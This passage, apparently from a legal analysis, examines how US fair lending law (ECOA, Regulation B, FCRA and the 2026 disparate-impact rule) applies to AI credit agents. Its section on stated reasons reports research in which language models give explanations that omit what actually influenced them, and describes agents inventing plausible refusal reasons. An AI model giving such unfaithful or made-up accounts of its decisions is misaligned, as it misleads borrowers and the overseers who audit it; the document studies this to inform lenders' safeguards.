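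For a credit agent, the new wording matters most where the agent puts people off without mentioning a prohibited characteristic. Suppose it sends an application link to most callers but usually not to callers with foreign accents. Under the old commentary, a regulator could have called this a discouraging practice, but under the new wording it would have no statement to point to. A caller who had already requested credit could still claim disparate treatment, but one who had only asked about rates might not count as an applicant. She would also be missing from the data that lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), because, as one commenter told the CFPB, a lender doesn't have to report a denial for someone who never applied.

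### A discouraging sentence that no employee wrote

Suppose an agent tells a caller, "Since you're retired, there's little point in applying." Nobody at the lender wrote that sentence, approved it or knew of it until the caller complained. Regulation B forbids the "creditor" to make such statements. The lender chose to have the agent speak for it, so there is little reason to attribute the words to anyone else.

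The phrase "knows or should know" creates a difficulty because a lender could argue that it can't know the effect of a sentence it doesn't know exists. The lender could also note that the CFPB summarizes the new ban as covering "statements of intent to discriminate", and argue that a sentence a model generated by chance expresses nobody's intent.

The text of the rule supports the opposite reading. The test is whether the lender knew, or should have known, how a reasonable person would understand the statement. The CFPB asks what "an objective creditor" would realize, and any lender that read this sentence would realize that, to a retired man, it means his age counts against him. Industry commenters had asked the agency to limit the ban to statements made with actual knowledge. It refused, explaining that a lender "cannot feign ignorance of the statement's effect".

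Even if a court required some warning that the agent might produce such a sentence, the lender could still be liable under the "should know" standard. A lender that had neither tested its agent with retired callers nor searched its transcripts would have trouble explaining why it shouldn't have known, while one that had done both could say it found nothing. The CFPB left such disputes to whoever decides the facts of each case, so lenders can't yet be sure how much testing is enough.

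The agent's instructions could be easier to judge. The CFPB lists "interview scripts that discourage applications on a prohibited basis" among its examples of prohibited practices. An employee's written instruction to steer retired callers away from long loans could fall under that example if it led the agent to discourage them from applying.

The woman who was told she would "probably not qualify" has no claim of discouragement based on those words alone, because they don't refer to a prohibited characteristic. If the agent had said them right after she mentioned her maternity leave, a reasonable person might connect the remark to her leave.

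### Forbidden questions and volunteered facts

Some questions are unlawful whatever the lender does with the answers. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids a lender to ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions such as the data that mortgage lenders must collect for the government. The lender may ask about immigration status and the number and ages of an applicant's dependents, but not about birth control or plans to have children. It generally may not ask whether an applicant for an individual unsecured loan is married.

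Unlike a paper form, an agent built to sound friendly might make small talk. If a caller mentions that she has just moved to be near her family, the agent might naturally ask where she is from, which could amount to an inquiry about national origin. If another caller says "we" are buying a car, the agent might ask whether her husband will be on the loan. The lender is allowed to ask whether anyone else will be liable for the debt, so the agent needs to use that neutral wording.

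A lender may not ask whether income comes from alimony, child support or separate maintenance unless it first tells applicants that they don't have to reveal such income if they don't want the lender to count it. The CFPB advises lenders to give the same notice before a general question about sources of income on an application form. Scripting the agent to ask every applicant "Do you have any other income?" is a sensible way to avoid missing weekend earnings, but the agent should give the notice first. It doesn't need to do so before asking specifically about wages from a second job.

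Applicants will also volunteer facts that the lender could not have asked for. Regulation B restricts what a lender requests, so hearing such a fact is not a violation, but using it may be. A lender may generally consider any information it obtains if it doesn't use that information to discriminate. However, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) bars a lender from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", unless the law permits or requires it. The CFPB's 2026 rule did not amend that provision.

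A statistically validated scoring system may use age, provided that it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against her. Any other system counts as "judgmental" and may consider age only to assess some relevant element of creditworthiness. A language model that decides on applications without such validation would presumably be judgmental, so it could not mark down a caller merely because she mentions that she is 71.

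A human loan officer can try to disregard a remark about a caller's religion. With a language model, the remark stays in the text from which the model produces every later reply, and an instruction to ignore it may not work. A safer design would remove the remark from that text before the agent's next reply, because withholding it only from the decision engine doesn't stop it from influencing the agent. The lender should still keep the remark in its records. According to Collazo, a lender must generally keep all written or recorded information about a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying her of its decision, which presumably includes the transcript of the chat in which she applied.

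## Whether an agent can give true and specific reasons for a refusal

American law requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to be accurate as well as specific. A language model can produce a convincing explanation for almost any decision, and a transcript can prove only what the agent told the applicant. The lender therefore needs another way to check whether the explanation matches the actual reasons for the refusal.

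### What counts as a reason

Section 701(d) of ECOA entitles an applicant to a statement of the specific reasons for an adverse action, and section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires the statement to give the principal reasons. A lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

The CFPB's official commentary requires the reasons for a refusal to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must disclose any single fact that causes an automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy. It must also disclose a factor whose link to creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car.

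A lender has to name the factors that counted against an applicant, but it doesn't have to explain how or why they did. A notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The lender also doesn't have to say what would have changed the result, which is the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested could be enough in Europe. An agent could therefore comply by naming the right factors in a few words, but even a detailed explanation would fail if it gave the wrong ones.

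Regulation B includes optional sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, such as "limited credit experience" and "unable to verify residence". The notes to the forms warn against treating the list as complete. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, last checked for updates in August 2026, a lender doesn't comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed" if that factor isn't the one it used. For example, a lender that counts only references from banks should say "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* also advises members that a ticked reason must be accurate for the individual consumer.

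### Why the source of a record matters

The FCRA requires its own notice, which helps the applicant find out where damaging information came from but doesn't replace ECOA's statement of reasons. If a lender refuses someone because her credit report shows late payments, the commentary requires the lender to name the late payments, not just say that it used a credit report.

When a lender uses a credit score in a refusal, the FCRA also requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. These factors explain the score and may differ from the lender's reasons for the refusal. For example, recent inquiries might have lowered an applicant's score the most, while the lender refused her because of an unpaid debt in collection. An agent given both lists could easily present the score factors as the reasons for the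 refusal.

The distinction between sources has become more important as lenders look beyond credit files. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported in November that the Federal Reserve had warned about rent and employment records, which can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. It also pointed out that an applicant's rights after a refusal based on her rental history depend on how the lender obtained the record. For a record of late rent, the differences are:

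| Where the lender got the record | What the FCRA requires after a refusal |
|---|---|
| A company that sells rental histories | A notice that names the company and tells her she can get a free copy of her report and dispute errors |
| Her landlord, whom the lender contacted directly | A notice that she can ask in writing, within 60 days, for the nature of the information |
| The applicant herself, or the lender's own files | No notice under these provisions |

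The first row applies because companies that sell rental histories can be consumer reporting agencies, according to Identity Guard's *FCRA Summary of Rights*, a reprint of the official summary. The second row follows from a separate provision, quoted in an FTC letter, that covers information from anyone other than a consumer reporting agency. ECOA entitles the applicant to the principal reasons for the refusal in all three cases.

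These sources are easy to confuse in a conversation. A caller might mention that she once paid her rent late, and the agent might fetch a rental history that shows four late payments. If the lender keeps only the agent's summary, "history of late rent", it can't tell which notice it must send. The agent's software should therefore record each fact with its source.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in a speech in Milan on November 16 that AI developers struggle to make their models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable", according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). He was speaking about finance generally, but an accurate notice of refusal depends on most of those qualities.

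### The two circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB addressed complex algorithms in two circulars, which advise the agencies that enforce consumer financial law. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm prevents it from identifying them. A lender therefore may not use a complex algorithm that leaves it unable to give "the specific and accurate reasons for adverse actions", as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) quoted the agency.

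In its second circular, released on September 19, 2023, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders may not rely on the sample checklist when its reasons don't specifically and accurately describe why they refused the applicant. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) summarized the CFPB's position on whether the checklist is enough for AI models as "in many circumstances, no". In one of the circular's examples, a lender using an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession. Giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be inadequate, even if the lender saw her profession as a sign of future earnings.

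Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, in the same notice that withdrew its circular on steering (Federal Register, 2025). It said that it wanted to issue less guidance, was cutting back its own enforcement, and saw no strong reason to protect those who had relied on the documents. It didn't say that either circular had misread the law.

The National Consumer Law Center emphasized that omission, arguing that the withdrawal did not change the statutes, the regulations or the official commentary, and that lawyers could still use a circular's reasoning if a court found it persuasive (NCLC 2025). The center writes for lawyers who represent consumers, so it has an interest in preserving that reasoning. But it is plainly right about the duty itself, which the April 2026 changes to Regulation B did not change either.

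Lenders lost some certainty, mainly about how much detail they must give. Under the notes to the sample forms, they still can't just tick the nearest box. The old circular's example about the applicant's profession went further, and a lender could now argue that so much precision isn't required, because the commentary accepts "length of residence" as a reason. A court might still agree with the circular, because "income" and "profession" are different factors.

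Many web pages don't reflect the withdrawal. *AI and Fair Lending* (Leung, 2026) still listed Circular 2023-03 as a current requirement in April 2026, eleven months after it was withdrawn. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page marks both circulars as withdrawn. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reported in July that the agency had issued a new "Circular 2026-03" on complex algorithms on May 5. This may be a mistake, since the number and content closely resemble those of the 2022 circular and other coverage is hard to find. Lenders shouldn't rely on the report without confirming it with the CFPB. As Liput describes it, the new circular would only restate the existing duty.

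### How a scorecard produces reasons

A lender using a scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and refuses anyone whose total is below a pass mark. To find the principal reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with a benchmark. The commentary describes two acceptable benchmarks: the average points of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the average of all applicants.

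Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 150:

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 40 | 55 | 15 | 70 | 30 |
| Share of card limits in use | 20 | 45 | 25 | 48 | 28 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 50 | 20 | 52 | 22 |
| Age of oldest account | 60 | 52 | none | 60 | none |
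| Total | 150 | 202 | | 230 | |

The first method ranks the applicant's use of her card limits as the main reason for the refusal, followed by her time in her job and then her missed payments. The second ranks missed payments first. A lender that listed only two reasons would leave out her missed payments if it used the first method and her time in the job if it used the second. Listing all three avoids the problem in this case, and the commentary forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason.

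Even a simple scorecard doesn't have a single true ranking of the reasons for a refusal. A ranking is still acceptable because the lender calculates it from the points that produced the refusal, using a method it chose in advance. Another person with the same scorecard could repeat the calculation and check the notice.

### Reasons from machine-learning models

Many machine-learning models don't add up separate points, because the effect of one factor can depend on another. A common solution is to use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among those who contributed to it. Software replaces an average applicant's details with the real applicant's, one factor at a time, and records how much the model's prediction changes each time. It does this in every possible order, or in a sample of orders, and averages the changes for each factor.

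A model might estimate a 5% risk of default for the average applicant and 17% for a borrower who differs from the average only in her high card balances and irregular income. The estimate would be 9% with only her card balances changed and 7% with only her income changed.

- If the software changes the card balances first, they add 4 points and the irregular income adds the remaining 8.
- If it changes the income first, that adds 2 points and the card balances add 10.

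On average, the card balances account for 7 of the 12 extra points and the irregular income for 5. The lender would list the card balances first.

Shapley values depend on choices, including which applicants represent the average. They can also mislead when factors usually move together, because the software may test combinations that rarely occur, such as a very low income with a very large mortgage. In a footnote to its 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that such explanations approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate them. The commentary accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of its two scorecard methods, but it doesn't discuss Shapley values. Their legal standing is therefore less certain than that of ordinary scorecard reasons, though they come from running the model that made the decision.

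### Why asking a language model is different

When a language model reads an application and outputs "decline", it does so through a calculation involving billions of stored numbers, in which any part of the text may have had some effect. If the lender then asks why, the model generates new text from a conversation that now includes the word "decline", without consulting a record of that calculation. The explanation could be correct, but nothing in the process guarantees it. Models have also learned from a great deal of writing about why lenders refuse people, so a false reason is likely to sound plausible.

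*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a small example of a model wrongly explaining how it reached a correct answer. The researchers traced part of the internal calculation as Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, its explanation was instead the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one.

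A lender could instead have the model write out its reasoning before it decides. This is probably better, because the written steps can then affect the decision. But the steps may still leave out other factors that affected it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Further training increased the rate of disclosure at first, but it soon leveled off.

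A borrower's remark about maternity leave could work like one of those hints. The model might refuse her credit partly because of the remark, but write sensible reasoning that mentions only her debts. A reviewer who read only that reasoning would find nothing wrong.

These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to lending, because the researchers designed the hints to tempt the models, and both models are well over a year old. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions without planted hints. They asked models to compare two things, then reversed the question, and looked for cases where a model gave contradictory answers and argued plausibly for each. They found this in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

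The same Claude model therefore looks very unreliable in one experiment and almost perfect in the other. The second experiment detects only contradictions, so it would miss a model whose reasons consistently omitted the same influence. Neither experiment involved credit. The mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues did, but it compared the models' reasons with the lenders', not with the models' calculations. The experiments show that a lender can't assume a model's stated reasons are complete, but they don't show how often a current credit agent would give wrong ones.

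### Finding a language model's reasons by testing it

A lender could ignore the model's explanation and find the reasons for a refusal by experiment. It would run the same application many times, change one fact, and run it many times again. Suppose the model approves the original application in 20 of 100 runs. Making the borrower's weekend earnings regular raises that to 70, removing her one missed payment raises it to 35, and lowering her rent raises it to 24. Her irregular earnings are then the main reason for the refusal, even if the model gave a different one.

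This test resembles the way a lender gets reasons from a machine-learning model, and it costs little to run. But it is harder to do with a conversation than with a form, because the borrower may have mentioned her weekend work in several places, along with her tiredness and her childcare, and the tester would have to rewrite all of these passages consistently. The test also shows what usually affects the model's decisions, which might differ from what led to the actual refusal.

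Researchers are also trying to read a model's calculation directly, as in the addition example. Lindsey and colleagues said in 2025 that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A lender needs reasons for every refusal, so a method with that success rate could support an investigation but not a system for issuing refusal notices.

The commentary is awkward to apply to language models. For a "judgmental" system, which is any system other than a validated score, the reasons must relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". A language model is not a person, and in a sense it reviews every word it receives. The lender would still have to identify the principal reasons and describe them accurately, and a list of everything the model had read would do neither. A lender might argue that any reason based on something in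 the application qualifies, but that would make the duty almost meaningless, since a model could refuse someone because of her accent and give her rent as the reason.

### Engine reasons relayed word for word

The safest arrangement is the split described earlier, in which the agent reads out the engine's reasons exactly as written. The lender can use the same text in the written notice.

Giving the engine's reasons satisfies the duty if they are accurate and specific, but the agent can make them incomplete by leaving out information before the engine runs. In the earlier example, the engine would have approved the borrower if the agent had recorded the $700 a month she earns from weekend work. If the agent leaves that income out because it judges it too irregular, the engine refuses her with the code "excessive obligations in relation to income", which doesn't tell her that her weekend income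 was excluded. She might then pay off debts when she needed to provide proof of her weekend earnings.

Under the commentary, a lender that combines a score with human judgment must take its reasons from the part of the system that the applicant failed, or from both parts if both contributed. A court could reasonably treat the agent's view of the weekend work as a judgmental part, in which case the notice should also list irregular employment or income. The lender can avoid the issue by having the agent record all the income and using the engine's rules to decide what counts.

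### Engine reasons in the agent's words

Lenders may want the agent to put the reasons more kindly or more clearly than a code does, and Regulation B doesn't require any particular wording. But a small change can name a different factor. If the engine's reason is "card balances too high relative to limits", an agent might say any of these:

| The agent's version | Does it match the engine's reason? |
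|---|---|
| "You're using most of the limit on your credit cards." | Yes |
| "You owe too much money." | Probably not, because her total debt may not have mattered |
| "Your payment record isn't strong enough." | No, this is a different factor |
| "Pay off $2,000 and we'll approve you." | No, this is a promise that the engine never made |

The legal consequences depend on which text serves as the notice. If the lender promptly sends the engine's exact reasons in writing, it should meet its duty under ECOA even if the agent misdescribed them on the phone. The agent's error could still mislead the borrower and might count as a deceptive practice under other law. It would also give her two conflicting accounts of the refusal, which would be useful evidence in a lawsuit. If the lender uses the agent's message as the notice, a wrong paraphrase makes the notice inaccurate.

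A lender that allows paraphrasing should have software compare each paraphrase with the reason code before the borrower hears it, or restrict the agent to several approved versions of each reason. Regulation B excuses inadvertent errors only if the lender had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid them, and a lender that never checked the paraphrases would have trouble showing that it did.

### Reasons the agent makes up

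An agent may also give reasons of its own, sometimes by accident, as when the engine returns a refusal without a code and the borrower asks why. The agent has her income and rent from the conversation, so it may cite one of them. The guess could be right, but the lender would have no basis for believing so, and if it were wrong, the stated reason wouldn't describe the factors actually considered. The agent should be able to say only that the lender will send the reasons in writing.

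True and specific reasons are harder to give when a language model both makes the decision and explains it. The law doesn't forbid this, but the model's explanation is weak evidence of why it refused someone, so the lender needs other evidence, such as repeated tests of the kind described above. A lender that can't produce such evidence is in the position the CFPB described in 2022, using an algorithm that prevents it from identifying its reasons.

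Few borrowers would discover that a plausible reason was false, because they would have no cause to doubt it and can't rerun the model. Supervisors and the lender's own auditors are more likely to find out, by testing the model across many applications and comparing the results with the stated reasons.

### Whether human underwriters do any better

People who defend the use of language models can reply that human underwriters also make up reasons, often without knowing it. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and they instead cited qualities such as the knit or the weave.

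It can seem unfair to demand more of a machine than of a loan officer, whose stated reasons may also be wrong. An officer who dislikes an applicant could point to the applicant's short time in a job and sincerely believe that was the reason for the refusal. The British loan examiners who were biased against immigrants and older applicants may well have had a respectable reason for each refusal. Regulation B has always let lenders rely on human judgment, and nobody inspects a loan officer's thinking to confirm the reasons she writes on the form.

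The argument has some force against replacing the agent with a loan officer to get truer reasons. It has much less force when the lender could use a decision engine, which can calculate its reasons. It also doesn't change the legal test, because a loan officer's false reason violates the duty too, even though it is difficult to detect.

A lender can have a language model judge the same applicant 100 times, with and without a missed payment and with no memory of earlier attempts, which it can't do with a loan officer. It may therefore be able to check a model's reasons better than it ever checked its employees'. But if the lender could have discovered with an inexpensive test that its agent's reasons were false, an examiner is unlikely to accept the excuse that people give false reasons too.

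## Whether unequal effects are still unlawful

A lender can give every refused applicant a true and specific reason and still unintentionally refuse Black applicants far more often than white ones. For nearly fifty years, federal regulators treated this pattern as a possible violation of ECOA. Since July 21, 2026, Regulation B has stated that unequal effects alone do not violate the act.

This change is especially important for credit agents because it is hard to prove that a language model intended to discriminate, or even that it can intend anything, but fairly easy to count whom it helped get a loan. The CFPB's rule doesn't settle whether unequal effects are unlawful, because courts may read ECOA differently and other federal and state laws still cover such effects.

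### How a disparate impact claim works

A borrower or regulator starts by showing that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender can then justify the practice by showing that it meets a legitimate business need. Even then, the lender loses if another practice would meet that need about as well with less disparity.

This argument comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high school diploma and certain test scores, which excluded many Black workers. The Supreme Court ruled against the employer because it had not shown that either requirement was related to job performance.

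A common measure of the effect is the adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. Suppose that a lender's agent takes applications for personal loans from 1,000 white people and 500 Black people, and leaves out income from a second job unless the applicant has held it for two years. The lender could instead count that income after six months:

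| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year rule | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 260 of 500 (52%) | 0.74 |
| Six-month rule | 740 of 1,000 (74%) | 330 of 500 (66%) | 0.89 |

Federal employment agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of adverse impact. ECOA has no such threshold, and a ratio can mislead when the numbers are small. If the lender had approved 14 of 20 white applicants and 5 of 10 Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.71, but approving one more Black applicant would raise it to 0.86. The lender had 1,500 applicants, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The gap also looks larger when refusal rates are compared, because under the two-year rule the lender refuses Black applicants 1.6 times as often as white applicants.

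The lender might justify the two-year rule by showing that people with newer second jobs default more often. But if its records showed almost the same losses under the six-month rule, it would have trouble defending the stricter one.

### What the 2026 rule changed

Regulation B used to state that Congress intended an "effects test" to apply when lenders judge creditworthiness. The CFPB replaced that sentence with one stating that ECOA does not provide for the test. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion violates ECOA only if it stands in for a protected characteristic (making it a "proxy") and the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of that characteristic.

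A lender that tells its agent to offer smaller loans in certain neighborhoods because Black people live there is deliberately using neighborhood as a proxy for race. But a model trained only to predict default might rate the same neighborhoods as riskier without anyone having designed the proxy.

The law is less clear if the lender discovers the pattern and keeps using the model. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court distinguished acting "because of" an effect on a group from acting "in spite of" it. If courts applied that distinction here, a lender that kept the model because it predicted default well would probably lack the necessary intent. The lender's awareness of the effect could still be evidence against it, particularly if it had rejected an equally accurate model without that effect.

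In its commentary on credit scoring, the CFPB also deleted a warning that neutral factors in a score could be challenged under the effects test. It kept a statement that disparate treatment "could conceivably occur" when a lender combines a score with individual discretion. That statement was presumably written with loan officers in mind, but an agent that decides which income to report to a decision engine has similar discretion.

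The CFPB mentions AI in its explanation of the new regulation, but not in the regulatory text. Opponents had argued that disparate impact claims are especially important for AI models because it is so hard to prove that anyone intended the result. The CFPB replied that borrowers could still challenge proxies and pretexts. It added that liability for unequal effects might burden AI developers and "impair the use of AI-driven models to expand credit access". In any case, it believed Congress had chosen not to impose such liability.

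The CFPB expects lenders to spend less on testing their models and searching for less harmful alternatives, and to experiment more with automated underwriting and new sources of data. It accepts that some consumers may be more likely to be refused credit or to pay more for it, but thinks other laws will limit this harm. It had too little data to estimate the savings or the harm, so its case for the rule rests mainly on its reading of the statute.

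Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' demographics to test for disparities. It declined, because the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, is suing to overturn the rule. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says industry comments suggested that lenders might stop looking for disparities and correcting them, for fear that the CFPB would treat the corrections as disparate treatment. That risk depends on the correction. Moving every applicant from the two-year rule to the six-month rule treats them all alike, but approving extra Black applicants who fail the two-year rule does not.

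### The argument over ECOA's wording

ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and the other listed characteristics. The CFPB compared this wording with that of laws the Supreme Court has held to cover disparate impact. The main federal employment discrimination law prohibits practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act prohibits actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court treated such wording as central, which refers to the consequences of an action as well as the actor's state of mind. ECOA has no similar phrase, so the CFPB concluded that it covers only disparate treatment.

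The National Fair Housing Alliance answers that "on the basis of" is itself effects-based language, because the Supreme Court used it in *Griggs* three years before Congress passed ECOA. This is not very convincing because, as the CFPB points out, the Court also used "because of" in the same opinion without any apparent difference in meaning.

Opponents of the rule have a better argument in the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans. That section bans discrimination in words much like ECOA's, with no phrase about consequences, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained this holding. It adds that the section, unlike ECOA, exempts property appraisers who consider neutral factors, and that this exemption would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful. But the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress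 added the exemption well after it wrote the section. It would be odd if a later provision about appraisers gave two similar bans on lending discrimination different scopes.

The two sides also disagree about ECOA's punitive damages provision, which requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was intentional. To opponents of the rule, this suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB thinks the phrase could refer to degrees of intention, including recklessness. A simpler explanation, which helps neither side much, is that ECOA also requires notices, and a lender can easily fail to send one by accident.

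### The committee reports and fifty years of practice

The history of the law supports the old interpretation, that ECOA covers disparate impact. In 1976, a Senate committee reported that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. A House report contained similar evidence. The Federal Reserve relied on these reports when it put the effects test into Regulation B in 1977. In 1994, the Justice Department and other federal agencies jointly confirmed this interpretation.

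The CFPB doesn't deny that the reports support disparate impact, but argues that they can't supply a meaning the statute's text lacks, because Congress votes on the text and not on the reports. As the CFPB notes, Congress reenacted all of ECOA in 1976. This weakens a further objection from some supporters of the rule, that the reports came two years after Congress first wrote the ban on discrimination in 1974.

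Congress also considered bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination, and passed neither. The alliance takes this as a sign that Congress accepted disparate impact claims. But bills fail for many reasons, and the Supreme Court has often warned against reading much into what Congress didn't do.

The courts have not settled whether ECOA covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed so without deciding. As the CFPB points out, these decisions contain little analysis of the statute's text, so the next court to consider the issue carefully will have few precedents to guide it.

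The CFPB also worries that the effects test pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, which could conflict with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The alliance responds that the agency gave no example of this from five decades of enforcement. It also argues that lending isn't zero-sum, because removing an unnecessary barrier helps borrowers of every group. The six-month rule, for example, raises approvals for white applicants as well. A lender could still adjust its results for each group to avoid liability, but that would be unlawful disparate treatment, and the effects test never required it.

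Overall, the CFPB's interpretation is plausible, but a court could reject it without straining the text.

### Why courts need not defer to the CFPB

Federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute until 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. A borrower can therefore still bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA, but the claim would succeed only if the court rejected the CFPB's interpretation, as the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains.

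The CFPB accepts that courts will ultimately decide whether unequal effects are unlawful. One industry commenter advised it to delete the old sentence about the effects test without adding a new one, saying the question belongs to the courts. But the agency added a new one, arguing that Regulation B had stated the opposite and needed a correction.

Under *Loper Bright*, courts also don't have to accept the Federal Reserve's 1977 interpretation. However, judges may give more weight to a view that an agency adopted soon after a law was passed and then held consistently, which helps the old interpretation more than the new one.

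ECOA's good-faith defense gives some protection to a lender that follows the new regulation, even if a court later rejects the regulation. Suppose a lender relies on it to adopt the two-year rule for second jobs in August 2026, and a court holds in 2028 that ECOA covers disparate impact. The lender would have a good argument that it owes no damages under ECOA for the refusals in between.

The good-faith defense might not cover refusals from before July 21, 2026, when Regulation B still contained the effects test, and applicants generally have five years to sue over them. A lender that chose the two-year rule to exclude Black applicants couldn't claim good faith. Because the defense is part of ECOA, it doesn't protect the lender from claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law.

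### The two lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first suit on May 27, 2026, in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. It was joined by Rise Economy, a California nonprofit, and by BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that test lenders' models for discrimination. The plaintiffs argue that the rule conflicts with ECOA and that the CFPB ignored evidence, allowed only 32 days for comments and failed to analyze the costs properly. They also argue that Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting director, had no lawful authority to issue the rule.

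BLDS and SolasAI say they have lost work because lenders are testing less. They have an interest in saying so, since they need to show harm to sue. But the claim is consistent with the CFPB's own forecast that lenders would spend less on testing.

The National Urban League and its co-plaintiff filed the second suit on October 29 in the federal district court in Massachusetts. The Legal Defense Fund and the National Consumer Law Center represent them, according to Rouzer.

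The answer may depend on which court hears the case. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., noted in a footnote to a 2006 decision that ECOA lacks effects-based language, but it didn't decide the issue. The CFPB doesn't list the federal appeals court for Massachusetts among those that have addressed it.

The National Consumer Law Center notes that the first suit doesn't ask the court to suspend the rule temporarily. Law360 described the litigation as ongoing when the second suit began, and news coverage since then hasn't reported a temporary suspension or a ruling, so lenders should treat the rule as in force.

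A victory for the plaintiffs might not settle what ECOA means. If a court overturned the rule because the comment period was too short, the old text would return, but the CFPB could propose the rule again with a longer comment period. A ruling that ECOA itself covers disparate impact would be much harder for the agency to undo with a new rule.

### What federal law still forbids

Disparate treatment remains unlawful for every kind of credit. The new commentary requires proof of intent when a lender uses a neutral criterion as a proxy, but sex and race are not neutral criteria. If an agent offers a woman a smaller loan because she is a woman, the lender can't rely on the new wording about proxies. The lender might argue that software can't intend anything, but ECOA forbids a lender to discriminate "on the basis of" sex, and the lender chose to let the software act for it. No court appears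 to have decided how this argument applies to a language model.

A caller whom an agent marks down for mentioning maternity leave has a fairly strong claim, because the remark is closely tied to sex. An agent that marks down everyone with irregular income uses a neutral criterion, even if it affects more women than men. A foreign accent falls somewhere in between, since it isn't on ECOA's list of prohibited grounds but is a proxy for national origin. An agent could mark callers down for it even if no one at the lender intended it to.

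Statistics can still support a claim of disparate treatment. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to declare that statistics alone are never enough, but the agency left that question to the courts. So a large unexplained gap in approvals could lead to an investigation, although the borrower or regulator would eventually need to connect the gap to different treatment.

The Fair Housing Act gives borrowers a wider claim on home loans. According to the National Consumer Law Center, it covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home, and other loans secured by one. A lender whose agent handles mortgages, as Better.com's Betsy does, should therefore still test for unequal effects. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but borrowers can bring disparate-impact claims without it because those claims rest on the Act itself,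 as the Supreme Court interpreted it in 2015.

The Fair Housing Act covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, disability and family status, but not age, marital status or income from public assistance, all of which ECOA protects. If a mortgage agent's neutral question about employment led it to turn away many retired people, they would have no disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act based on their age. Older civil rights statutes that apply to contracts and property don't allow disparate impact claims either, because they require proof of intentional discrimination.

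### State law and the Earnest settlement

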